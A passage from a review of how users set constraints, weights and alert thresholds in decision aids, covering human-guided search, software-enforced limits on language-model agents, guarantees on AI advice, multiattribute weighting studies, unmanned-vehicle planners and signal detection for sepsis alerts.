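Jagannathan and Ma found that, with the ban in place, estimating the covariance matrix directly from past returns worked as well as more sophisticated methods. *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*, by Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, later corrected the 2003 proof, which had left out a term needed when investors also cap the size of each holding. The original propositions still hold. One is that, when returns are normally distributed, the adjusted matrix fits the data best among all matrices whose least risky portfolio obeys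 the limits. An investor can therefore impose the limits on either the portfolio or the estimate and get the same answer.

By this argument, a wrong limit helps only if it takes effect mainly where the estimates are too extreme, and if the errors it removes would do more harm than losing the good options it excludes. A user who adds a limit for some other reason can't count on this benefit.

### Limits that exclude too much or too little

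In a simplified protein-folding puzzle, restricting the search helped a program find a better answer but probably kept it from finding the best one available. The task is to lay a chain of 85 amino acids on a grid so that its energy is as low as possible. *Human-Guided Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2003) reports that a genetic algorithm had reached an energy of −47. Another program reached −52, the conjectured minimum, but only after its designers restricted about 40 percent of the chain to one of three shapes. Klau and colleagues' program searched without those restrictions and found several arrangements at −53.

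The arrangements at −53 were unstructured, so the restrictions had probably excluded them. Users can't notice this kind of loss from the answer alone, because the aid doesn't show what it excluded. Shadow prices give some warning, but only about small changes to a limit. An aid could do more by repeating the search without the limit and showing both answers.

A limit can also exclude too little. The freight planner uses all 36 worker-hours because its score gives no credit for a margin, so one slow loader would delay the flight. Optimizers often return answers at the edge of a limit. The eastern route that met the pilots' strictest weather limits also left no margin for error in the forecast. A user who wants a margin has to set one, for example by limiting the planner to 32 hours.

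### Limits that users add and lift during a search

In the Human-Guided Search project at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, Klau and colleagues developed software that lets users limit a search while it is running and lift the limits later. The software displays one current solution, such as a set of delivery routes, and the user assigns high, medium or low mobility to each element, such as a customer. Every change the search makes must start from a high-mobility element and must not alter a low-mobility one.

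Suppose a solution is an ordering of seven items, and the search can only swap neighbors. The user freezes item 3 and gives items 5 and 6 medium mobility, so those two can't swap with each other. The first two items can then take two orders and the last four can take 12, which leaves 24 of the 5,040 possible orderings. (Klau and colleagues give the total as 12, which seems to leave out the first pair.)

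Freezing can also get a search out of a dead end. In the Delivery task, one truck has to deliver as many packages as possible within a maximum distance, and the search adds or removes a few customers at a time. Removing one customer from a distant cluster hardly shortens the route, so the search tends to keep the whole cluster. A user can remove the cluster, freeze those customers out of the route and restart the search, which can then use the saved distance to reach other customers. Most attempts to escape a dead end failed, but a series of attempts often produced a new best solution.

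In *Human-Guided Tabu Search*, Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2002) tested this with seven people after training them for two to four hours. Participants worked on Delivery or Crossing, which involves rearranging a network diagram so that as few lines as possible cross. They had ten minutes per problem to guide a tabu search, a method that repeatedly moves to the best nearby solution while avoiding changes it has just made. The researchers also ran the same search unguided for 150 minutes on each problem.

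On average, the unguided search took 61 minutes to match the guided result in Delivery and 79 minutes in Crossing. The counts are less impressive, especially for Delivery:

| Length of unguided search | Delivery: guided result better / worse | Crossing: guided result better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 20 minutes | 10 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
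| 150 minutes | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

After 20 minutes, the unguided search had beaten half of the guided Delivery results. The average time it needed was much higher, at 61 minutes, because on a few problems the guided result stayed ahead for hours. In Crossing, the guided results that lost to the full 150-minute search lost by about seven crossings on average, while those that won did so by about two. The participants were students at selective universities. Klau and colleagues wanted to show that some people can guide a search, and did not claim that most can.

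In a second experiment, experienced users, including some of the researchers, spent half an hour improving solutions that had already had five hours of unguided search. In Delivery and a job-scheduling task, their results were slightly better than those from ten more hours of unguided search. In Crossing, unguided search did slightly better on average, mainly because it found a much better solution to one problem.

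Other tasks gave similar results. On a standard set of truck-routing problems, 90 minutes of computation followed by 90 minutes of user guidance produced routes that needed 11.88 vehicles on average. The program's routes needed 12.06 after it ran alone for 20 hours, and the best known solutions needed 11.5. In a task of packing rectangles into a strip, users got one percentage point closer to the optimum in about 15 minutes than the program had in two hours, but the comparison was not entirely fair because they knew what score they had to reach. On the protein puzzle, however, users found the search hard to guide, and the program set the record on its own.

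These searches ran on computers from around 2002, so an hour of unguided search would now take much less time. Klau and colleagues asked whether faster algorithms would make guidance more or less valuable. The problems were also small, with at most a few hundred elements. In *Human-guided search*, Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2009) applied the method to a much larger problem, planning a year of air transport.

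### Which parts of guiding a search people do well

A user who guides a search has to decide where to look and when to stop. Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001) tested these skills separately in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, with three experienced users and truck-routing schedules for 100 customers.

In the first task, users set mobilities on ten schedules and the program searched each one for up to two minutes. These focused searches improved 63 percent of the schedules, compared with 50 percent for unfocused searches. The researchers had chosen the schedules so that unfocused searches would improve half of them. All three users' searches were clearly ahead of the unfocused ones for the first 30 to 40 seconds, but only one user's still were after two minutes. A narrow search finds good solutions in its region quickly, but with more time a wide search can find solutions that the narrow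 one excluded. Scott and colleagues suggested that the software could gradually relax the user's limits or encourage shorter searches.

Users were worse at identifying individual customers whose reassignment would improve a schedule. Random choices would have been right about 11 percent of the time, and the three users were right 16, 19 and 9 percent of the time. They found the task very frustrating.

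They were better at deciding when to stop. They stopped the search after just under a minute on average and got 74 to 81 percent of the improvement available in two minutes. Stopping every search at 60 seconds would have given 68 percent.

Scott and colleagues then gave two novices two hours of training and about 40 schedules each. Their focused searches improved 68 percent of the schedules, compared with 56 percent for unfocused searches, but the two novices often succeeded on different schedules. These figures are imprecise because there were so few participants, but they suggest that people are better at choosing which region to search than at choosing individual moves, and that a second person may see a region the first one missed.

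### Limits in a prompt and limits in software

A user can type a limit into a language model's prompt, such as "never book a flight that costs more than $500". The instruction makes bookings above $500 less likely but doesn't rule them out, so it works like a soft constraint with an unknown penalty.

Alternatively, software around the model can enforce the limit. If the booking program refuses every fare above $500, the model can request a more expensive flight but can't buy it, unless the program has a bug or the model has another way to pay.

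The difference grows with the number of actions. If a model breaks a prompted limit in 1 percent of its actions, independently each time, the chance of at least one breach over 200 actions is 87 percent. A user who reads a single answer might accept a 1 percent risk, but the same rate would be dangerous in an agent that spends money or deletes files all day.

Enforcement works only for conditions that software can test. A program can check whether a fare exceeds $500, but it can't apply "avoid tiring journeys" until someone defines the phrase. If the definition is "no layover longer than three hours", the model can still book a flight that leaves at four in the morning. Users therefore need both enforced limits and instructions to the model, and it makes sense to use enforcement where a violation would be harmful or hard to undo. The booking program should also return the reason for each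 refusal. Otherwise the model may keep trying fares that the limit rules out, or report that no flights exist.

### Enforcing a limit on how often an AI misleads its user

Some requirements apply to a whole series of conversations. A doctor might want an AI system that rarely talks her out of a correct diagnosis and usually supplies the correct one when she has missed it. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, developed a method for enforcing such requirements.

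In each round, the user gives a list of possible answers and a message, and the AI replies with its own list and message. The user decides when to stop, and the true answer comes out afterwards. The user specifies two things in advance:

- when the AI's list must keep a correct answer that the user already has, and in what share of cases, ε, it may fail to
- when the AI's list must supply a correct answer that the user lacks, and in what share of cases, δ, it may fail to.

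Noorani and colleagues call the first kind of failure counterfactual harm and the aim of the second requirement complementarity. The user can choose how strict the rules are. For example, the harm rule might apply whenever the user's latest list contains the right answer, only when the last two lists both contain it, or whenever any earlier list contained it.

The software around the model then decides which answers go on the AI's list. It gives each possible answer a score of one minus the probability that the model assigns to it, and includes the answer if the score is below a cutoff. Answers the user has proposed have one cutoff, and answers the user has not proposed have another. After each case, the software adjusts the first cutoff by

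η × (E − ε)

where *E* is 1 if the AI's list wrongly dropped the user's correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *η* is a step size. With ε at 5 percent and η at 0.1, each failure raises the cutoff by 0.095, so later lists keep more of the user's answers. Each case without a failure lowers it by 0.005, to a minimum of zero. One failure therefore cancels 19 successes, and the cutoff settles where about one case in 20 fails. The second cutoff works the same way with δ.

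Noorani and colleagues prove that after *T* cases, the share of cases with a harm failure is at most

ε + (1 + η) / (ηT)

With the same settings, this bound is 16 percent after 100 cases and about 6 percent after 1,000, so the guarantee is weak at first.

The proof holds for any sequence of cases, any user behavior and any model, but it has two conditions. The software must receive the true answer after each case, before it sets the cutoffs for the next one. It must also never turn out, in hindsight, that a rule applied to a round where the software had not applied it. The first condition is harder to meet in many settings. For example, a doctor may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis or never get one.

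Users could easily take the guarantee to mean more than it does. The 5 percent is a share of all cases, including those where the user never had the right answer. If the user has it in only a fifth of cases, the AI could drop it in a quarter of those and still meet the target. The guarantee sets no limit on the length of the lists, so a list of every possible diagnosis would satisfy both requirements. It also doesn't constrain the model's messages, which could still include arguments against an answer that the software has kept.

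Noorani and colleagues tested whether better lists lead to better decisions in an experiment with 50 people, who each did 20 trials. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving three consecutive numbers. The AI, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, worked from a noisy version of the image. Participants then looked again for half a second, saw the AI's list and revised their guess. The AI replied once more before they gave a final answer.

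The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three settings. Those whose AI had a 30 percent harm target abandoned correct answers more often than those whose AI had a 5 percent target. In a separate comparison, a stricter target for supplying missing answers helped people recover from wrong guesses more often.

The list also made a large difference within each group. In the group with targets of 5 percent for harm and 50 percent for missing answers, people gave up a correct answer in 5 percent of trials where the AI's list kept it and 35 percent of trials where the list dropped it. Some of that gap may come from harder images, which could have misled both the person and the AI. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups more reliable, but no group worked alone or used the same model without the cutoffs. The study therefore shows that the targets affect people's decisions,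 but not how much the method improves on ordinary use of the model.

The method also needs a fixed set of possible answers, such as diagnoses or counts. Treatment plans and legal arguments have no such set, and Noorani and colleagues leave open-ended answers like these to future work.

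## What does changing an aid's weights do, and can users choose good ones?

Changing an aid's weights changes its answer only when the options involve a trade-off, and the aid cannot give some reasonable answers whatever its weights are. Users can usually say which considerations matter to them and roughly in what order, but there is little evidence that the weights they set lead to better decisions. In the most direct experiment, operators who could re-weight a planner's goals during a mission did no better overall than operators whose planner had fixed weights.

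### What a weight means

Many aids use a weighted sum like the route planner's, but pick the option with the highest score:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where *xᵢ* is the option's value on factor *i* and *wᵢ* is that factor's weight.

A weight can't be interpreted until the range of its factor is fixed. *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints* (Faltings, Pu and Zhang, 2005) gives the example of someone who works in the center of a Swiss city and is choosing between four apartments. An apartment gains 1 point for each franc of rent below 700 and 20 points for each square meter above 30, and it loses points at the same rates in the other direction. Location adds 200 points for the center, 100 for Morges and nothing for Renens.

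| Apartment | Rent | Size | Location | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 25 | Center | 0 |
| 2 | 600 | 24 | Renens | −20 |
| 3 | 900 | 30 | Morges | −100 |
| 4 | 800 | 35 | Renens | 0 |

Location has the largest weight, at 100 points a step, and rent has the smallest. But the rents differ by up to 300 francs, which is worth 300 points. The sizes differ by up to 11 square meters, worth 220 points, and location is worth at most 200 points. Rent therefore has the most influence on this choice and location the least, despite their weights.

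Designers often deal with this by rescaling every factor so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) does this in an interface for choosing a robot's route. On this scale, the weights in the apartment example would be 300 for rent, 220 for size and 200 for location, and the user could compare them directly.

The drawback is that the right weights now depend on which options are on the list. Suppose a fifth apartment appears with a rent of 2,000 francs and a size and location within the existing ranges. The rents now span 1,400 francs, so the 300-franc difference between apartments 2 and 3 is worth only 64 points. Apartment 2 goes from 80 points ahead of apartment 3 to 156 points behind, although neither the apartments nor the weights have changed. To express the same preferences as before, the user would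 have to raise the weight on rent to 1,400.

People don't seem to make this correction when they rate how important each factor is. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which weights obtained this way did not change with the factor's range. "How important is rent?" is hard to answer consistently because it includes no amounts, while "How much size would you give up to pay 600 instead of 900?" at least has a definite answer.

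### A balanced option that no weights can select

Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1) on two factors. If the weights are *w* and 1 − *w*, the total scores are *w*, 0.45 and 1 − *w*. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the balanced option never wins. A user who moves a slider for *w* from 0 to 1 will see the answer switch from (0, 1) to (1, 0) at the midpoint, but will never see the balanced option. A hard constraint of at least 0.4 on each factor selects that option.

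The same thing happens on any trade-off curve that bulges inward, toward the point where both factors are at their worst. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, describes trade-offs with the curves

x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1

If *a* is 2, the curve bulges outward and its middle point is about (0.71, 0.71). Equal weights select that point, and other weights select other points along the curve. If *a* is 0.5, the curve bulges inward, its middle point is (0.25, 0.25), and every weighted sum selects one of the two ends. On an outward curve, a user can reach the same point with a limit or a weight, because the limit's shadow price gives the matching weight. On an inward curve, only a limit can reach the points between the ends, and the user has to set it at a sensible level. For example, a minimum of 0.5 on each factor would have ruled out all three options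 above.

An aid can also use a rule that favors balance, for example by scoring each option on its worst factor, which gives the balanced option 0.45 and the others zero. Faltings and colleagues describe this rule but almost always used weighted sums in their own systems, because users expected a gain on one factor to make up for a loss on another. Shaikh and Goodrich's interface instead starts from a set of routes that are all defensible trade-offs and picks the one whose scores are closest in proportion to the user's weights. With equal weights, this method would pick the balanced option (0.45, 0.45).

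### When re-weighting changes little

The best-known argument that weights matter less than people think is in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit past cases, while an improper one sets them another way, such as making them all equal. Dawes compared both kinds with human judges on several prediction tasks. The figures below are correlations between predictions and actual outcomes, so 1 would be perfect.

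| Outcome to predict | Judges | Weights inferred from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

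Equal weights beat fitted weights for the grades and the faculty ratings. Fitted weights were clearly better only for the patients, where the researchers had about 78 cases for each of the formula's 11 test scores. For the grades, they had nine cases per factor. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per factor to predict new cases better than equal weights do.

Researchers inferred the weights that best reproduced each judge's predictions, then applied those weights consistently. The resulting formulas predicted better than the judges did, but random weights did about as well as the inferred ones or better, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. The judges evidently knew that higher test scores were a good sign, but their sense of how much each factor should count added little or nothing. However, the judges never stated these weights, and people who set weights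 deliberately might do better or worse.

Weights matter so little here because predictions hardly change near the best weights, a property researchers call a flat maximum. Suppose one formula gives the first of two unrelated factors twice as much weight as the second, and another does the reverse. Their scores still have a correlation of 0.80, or 0.93 if the factors themselves have a correlation of 0.5.

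Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated the average cost of using equal weights when the factors are unrelated and the true weights lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The cost is about two percentage points of explained variance for each factor. (Wainer gives half that figure, because his calculation leaves out a factor of two.)

Dawes concluded that people are good at picking factors and bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did. This suggests that a user will often improve a prediction more by adding a missing factor, or by correcting one that counts in the wrong direction, than by adjusting a weight.

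### When re-weighting changes a lot

Dawes's examples mostly involve factors that tend to agree, such as test scores and grades. McClelland pointed out that factors conflict in the choices where people need an aid. Nobody needs an aid to choose between an applicant with high scores and high grades and one with low scores and low grades. Once an aid has removed every option that is worse than another on both factors, any remaining option that is better than another on one factor must be worse on the other.

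In these conditions, equal weights can be a poor substitute for the user's own. Suppose the user's true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the two factors are uncorrelated, equal-weight scores explain 80 percent of the variance in the user's true scores. If the options lie on McClelland's outward curve with *a* equal to 2, the factors have a correlation of −0.93 and equal-weight scores explain only about 12 percent. On that curve, ignoring the less important factor matches the true scores more closely than equal weights do whenever the larger true weight is above 0.58.

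Poor weights harm the decision less than the 12 percent suggests. On the same curve, the best option is worth 0.79 to this user, and equal weights select an option worth 0.71, about 11 percent less. Ignoring the second factor gives an option worth 0.75. Poor weights can therefore put good options in the wrong order without leading to a terrible choice.

Changing the weights can still change which option comes first. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, reanalyzed data from the Automobile Club of Southern California, which had scored 24 cars on 11 factors. A car could earn up to 20 points for fuel economy and up to 3 for a small turning circle. Some factors conflicted, since a lighter car uses less fuel but may have a rougher ride and less room. Each of the three weighting schemes Newman applied ranked a different car first.

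A decision about handgun ammunition for the Denver police, which Dawes and McClelland both discuss, shows how their arguments fit together. In 1974 the police wanted a bullet that would be more likely to stop an attacker, while opponents feared worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers proposed equal ones. Using the formula, they identified a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

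For Dawes, the case shows how much people can achieve by choosing the right factors and adding them up. But the researchers had set aside every bullet that another bullet beat, which left only eight, and any sensible weights would have picked one of those. McClelland gives the correlation between stopping power and safety as −0.98, so the choice among good bullets could depend heavily on the weights. "Equal" weights also favored safety, giving it about two-thirds of the total weight, because they counted two almost perfectly correlated kinds of risk separately.

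### What operators did with adjustable weights

Entering a trade-off into an aid is fairly easy. Shaikh and Goodrich asked 24 people to choose routes for a robot that had to move quickly, stay out of enemies' sight and keep away from obstacles. Participants set the balance with sliders, by mixing colors on a palette, or by pointing to a spot in a colored triangle. With each method, their settings matched the intended trade-off with at least 90 percent accuracy. They were slower and less accurate when they drew routes themselves.

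The accuracy measure is lenient, however. It is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, so a person who meant to weight two goals equally could set them to 74 and 26 percent and still score 90. Written instructions also told participants what to aim for, so the experiment tested whether people can enter a trade-off, not whether they can choose a good one.

Researchers at MIT studied what happens when people choose for themselves under time pressure, using a simulation in which one operator supervises several unmanned vehicles that search for targets, track them and attack hostile ones. Cummings, How and colleagues found in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that human guidance improved performance by up to 50 percent, but did not significantly help with tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. Operators in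 that study could tell the planner which areas to search and which tasks to include, but could not change its objective function.

Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, added that control. Thirty people took part, mostly students, and only one had military experience. Each supervised four vehicles, and the planner proposed schedules for them to accept, reject or modify. The researchers divided the participants into groups of ten:

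- The fixed group used the planner's built-in objective function.
- The single-goal group could give priority to one of five goals at a time: covering new ground, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel.
- The multiple-goal group could give priority to any combination of the five.

The researchers let users only turn each goal on or off, because people who adjust a number from a starting value often don't move it far enough. A selected goal had a weight of 1, and an unselected one had a weight of 0.05, or 0 if the goal was destroying targets.

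Each participant completed two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. The changing orders began with "cover as much area as possible" and a ban on attacks, and ended with an order to destroy all hostile targets.

Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched, the targets they found and tracked, or the hostile targets they destroyed. The single-goal group did find more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the main aim. But three of its ten members destroyed a target while the ban on attacks was in force, and none of the other 20 participants did. That difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test), although it is based on three people.

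Clare and colleagues could not tell whether inexperience, training or the design caused these errors, but they suspected the amount of switching. The single-goal group changed its priorities 28 times per mission on average, or about once every 42 seconds, compared with 12 times for the multiple-goal group. Four of the ten complained in writing that they could choose only one goal. A ban on attacks also works better as a hard constraint than as a weight. Software that blocked weapon launches for the first ten minutes would have prevented all three violations, whatever goal the operator had selected.

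The extra control did not seem to overload anyone. The groups were busy for similar shares of the mission and rated their workload similarly. During the changing mission, the multiple-goal group answered text messages faster than the fixed group, which suggests its members had some attention to spare. Both groups that could set goals were also more accurate at updating the status of unidentified targets.

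The effect on trust was mixed. The multiple-goal group rated its own performance and confidence higher than the other two groups did, though its overall results were no better. Its members were not significantly more satisfied with the planner's schedules, and one wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things".

With ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The built-in objective function also used a different formula from the adjustable ones, so the groups differed in more than their control over the weights. No group had a planner that changed its own weights when the orders changed. Clare and colleagues therefore did not establish whether people set the weights better than a designer could have in advance.

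They also describe an earlier experiment in which re-weighting appeared to make plans worse. Forest and colleagues asked six people to plan missions for several unmanned aircraft before takeoff. Some versions of the software let participants change the weights of five factors, including target value, risk and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to maximize target value and minimize time, and the best plans on those two measures came from a version that didn't let them change the weights.

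Participants nevertheless rated the version with the most control highest, and said afterwards that they had considered risk as they saw it. Their plans may have been worse, or better in a way that the two measures did not capture. To find out, the researchers would have needed a measure of plan quality that included risk.

### Preferences that people discover by looking at options

Users who set weights before they see any options may leave out something that matters to them. Faltings and colleagues give the example of a traveler who doesn't think to mention connecting airports until the aid proposes changing planes at one he dislikes.

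Questions asked in advance can also cause the aid to miss good options. Suppose a traveler needs to arrive by 15:00, but the aid asks when she wants to leave. She assumes she will have to change planes and travel for five hours, so she answers 10:00. The aid then misses a new direct flight that leaves at 12:30 and lands at 14:30. Better weights would not help, because the aid is scoring departure time instead of arrival time.

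In the apartment example, apartments 1 and 4 are tied at zero when the weight on size is 20. If the user raises that weight to 30, apartment 4 rises to 50 and apartment 1 falls to −50. An aid could show that the answer changes at exactly 20. The user would then only have to decide whether an extra square meter is worth more or less than 20 francs, which is much easier than choosing an exact weight.

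The user might also think of new factors while looking at the apartments. She may notice that apartment 4 is two minutes from a bus stop and add 100 points for that. Or she may realize that Morges has the best school for her children and add 200 points for Morges, which puts apartment 3 first. The original formula didn't include buses or schools, so no change to its weights could have had the same effect.

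Faltings and colleagues recommend example critiquing, in which the aid shows complete options and the user responds by adding, removing or re-weighting preferences. In ordinary critiquing, the aid critiques the user's proposals. Their travel planner, ISY-travel, displayed 30 itineraries at a time and recalculated them when the user changed a preference. If no itinerary met every preference, it showed the closest ones and marked the violations in red. Faltings and colleagues say that users found trips closer to their wishes, with less effort, than with traditional tools such as Travelocity, but they give no figures.

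One risk of working this way is that a user who has already chosen apartment 3 can keep adding reasons until it scores highest, so the score only confirms her choice. The risk is more serious in hiring or admissions, where a committee might adjust its criteria to suit a favorite candidate. A committee could reduce this risk by testing its criteria on trial cases and settling them before it sees the real applicants.

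### Tools for testing criteria

Some software already lets users try out weights on real options. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, in *DARE* (2026), cite ValueCharts and LineUp, which display the options side by side and update the ranking as the user changes a weight. With another tool, Podium, the user instead ranks some of the options and the software infers the weights. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara object that most such tools assume the user knows the criteria at the start, and they propose a framework in which people and software develop the criteria together. They also cite a review of 88 visualization tools for decisions, only five of which used AI methods.

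InDecision uses a language model to help people work out their criteria before they decide (Castañeda, Stec and colleagues, 2025, *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision*). The user describes the decision, and the model generates eight options, some of them meant to challenge what the user has said. The user picks three. The model then suggests up to six criteria that might explain the selection, and the user ranks them, deletes some or adds others. The model offers narrower meanings for each remaining criterion. For example, "research acumen" could mean published work or experimental design. The cycle repeats with eight new options until the user is satisfied.

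Castañeda and colleagues developed the tool with 11 people, who each used it to think about an important decision in their own life. Some had seen their decision as a choice between two options and were surprised by useful ones in between. Participants often thought of new criteria while looking at the options, but had forgotten most of them by the time the tool prompted for them. Some found a simple ranking too limited because one criterion mattered only if another was met. A weighted sum can't express this without an extra term. The pilots had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

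The model invents the options, so their ranges may also be wrong. Suppose the invented apartments cost between 600 and 2,000 francs and the real ones between 700 and 800. A user could conclude that rent matters most to her and then apply that weight to a choice in which rent hardly varies. She should check her weights again once she has the real list.

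## Can users set the threshold at which an aid raises an alert?

Users can usually tell whether a threshold should go up or down, but they tend not to move it far enough. They learn little from ordinary use about whether they chose well. Showing them how often the alerts would be right helps in some conditions and hurts in others. In recent studies of AI for breast screening, developers, researchers and hospitals chose the threshold, not the radiologist reading the scan. Even these groups sometimes had to change it after seeing how many women the software flagged.

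### How a threshold trades misses for false alarms

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions between two possibilities, such as whether or not a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Suppose a hospital aid scores each patient for signs of sepsis. Patients with sepsis tend to score higher, but some patients without it score high too, so the two groups' scores overlap. The theory usually treats the scores in each group as a bell-shaped normal distribution, with the same spread in both.

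The aid raises an alert when a score is above the threshold, which gives four possible outcomes:

- a hit, when the patient has sepsis and the aid raises an alert
- a miss, when the patient has sepsis and the aid stays silent
- a false alarm, when the patient does not have sepsis and the aid raises an alert
- a correct rejection, when the patient does not have sepsis and the aid stays silent.

A detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations. Doctors use "sensitivity" differently, to mean the share of events a test catches. A larger d′ means less overlap between the groups and fewer errors of both kinds. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′, so it can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

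Suppose the average score is 0 for patients without sepsis and 2 for patients with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so that d′ is 2. Suppose also that the base rate, the share of the aid's cases in which the event occurs, is 2 percent. Among 10,000 patients, 200 then have sepsis and 9,800 do not.

| Threshold | Events caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right | Silences that are right |
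|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the midpoint) | 168 (84%) | 1,555 | 10% | 99.6% |
| 2 (one standard deviation higher) | 100 (50%) | 223 | 31% | 99.0% |

Most alerts are false at both settings because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to 1. At the midpoint, the aid flags 84 percent of the 200 patients with sepsis and 16 percent of the 9,800 without it, which produces about 168 true alerts and 1,568 false ones.

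The last two columns give predictive values, which are the probabilities that an alert is correct and that the absence of an alert is correct. These depend on the base rate, unlike the shares of events caught and of non-events wrongly flagged. If sepsis became five times as common, 37 percent of alerts at the midpoint would be right instead of 10 percent. Any probabilities the aid reported would also need correcting.

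People often confuse the share of cases a test detects with the share of its positive results that are correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80 percent of cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of women have cancer, then among 1,000 women the test flags 8 of the 10 with cancer and 99 of the 990 without it, so only about 7 percent of positive results are correct. Physicians asked for this figure have mistakenly answered 80 percent.

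### What the best threshold depends on

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on what each outcome is worth. The theory expresses it as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more common a score is among events than among non-events. In the sepsis example, β is 1 at the midpoint and 7.4 one standard deviation higher. The aid should raise an alert when the ratio for a patient's score is above

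β* = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_correct rejection − V_false alarm) / (V_hit − V_miss)]

Here *P* is the base rate and each *V* is the value of an outcome. The first bracket is the odds against an event, which are 49 to 1 for sepsis. The rarer the event, the stronger the evidence should be before the aid raises an alert. In the second bracket, the numerator is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly staying silent, and the denominator is how much worse a miss is than a hit. The best threshold therefore rises as false alarms become more harmful and falls as misses do.

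The formula comes from the case of a patient whose score is exactly on the threshold. An alert gains V_hit − V_miss if the patient has sepsis and loses V_correct rejection − V_false alarm if not. At the best threshold, the expected gain equals the expected loss, because if the expected gain were larger, the aid should also alert for slightly lower scores.

The table shows the best threshold in the sepsis example for several costs of a miss.

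| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β* | Best threshold | Events caught | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 2.95 | 17% | 69% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.80 | 58% | 25% |
| 49 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 91% | 7% |

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, 93 percent of alerts are false at the best possible setting, so a high share of false alarms is not evidence of a badly set threshold. Acting on every alert can be worthwhile even when most are false. If a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, it is worth acting whenever more than 2 percent of alerts are right.

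### Why false alarms push users to raise the threshold

A nurse who uses the aid at its midpoint setting sees nine false alarms for every correct alert. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation would remove 86 percent of the false alarms and triple the share of alerts that are right, but it would also add 68 missed patients for every 10,000. That is about 20 false alarms avoided for each extra miss, so the change is an improvement only if a miss does less harm than 20 false alarms. It would look like an improvement to the nurse however much harm a miss does, because a missed patient produces no alert and 99 percent of the patients without an alert would still not need one.

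Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, write that the correct threshold is hard to work out, especially because users respond strongly to false alarms, and that users have difficulty collecting the information they would need. They conclude that users often cannot identify the best settings and are therefore unlikely to choose adequate ones.

The second obstacle is severe when events are rare. Suppose a ward assesses 100 patients a week, two of whom have sepsis, and the staff want to know whether they can safely raise the threshold by half a standard deviation. The change would cut the share of sepsis cases caught from 84 to 69 percent. The staff would need about 120 sepsis cases at each setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this drop with a standard statistical test, and collecting them would take more than a year per setting.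 They could detect the fall in false alarms, from 16 to 7 percent of patients without sepsis, within about two weeks at each setting.

This calculation assumes that staff eventually learn about every miss. In breast screening, they may not learn about a missed cancer until the woman's next appointment three years later.

### What people do when they set the threshold

*User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) tested how well people set thresholds in a simulated factory. In the first experiment, 72 engineering students decided whether to produce or discard each item in a batch. Their only evidence about an item was a red or green signal. They set the threshold at which the signal turned red, and could change it after every ten items.

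All participants knew whether 15 or 85 percent of the items were faulty and how many points they would lose for each kind of error. One group received no other information. Another group also saw diagnostic values for any threshold they considered, meaning how often the signal would be red for faulty items and for intact ones. The third group saw predictive values, meaning how often a red or green signal would be right.

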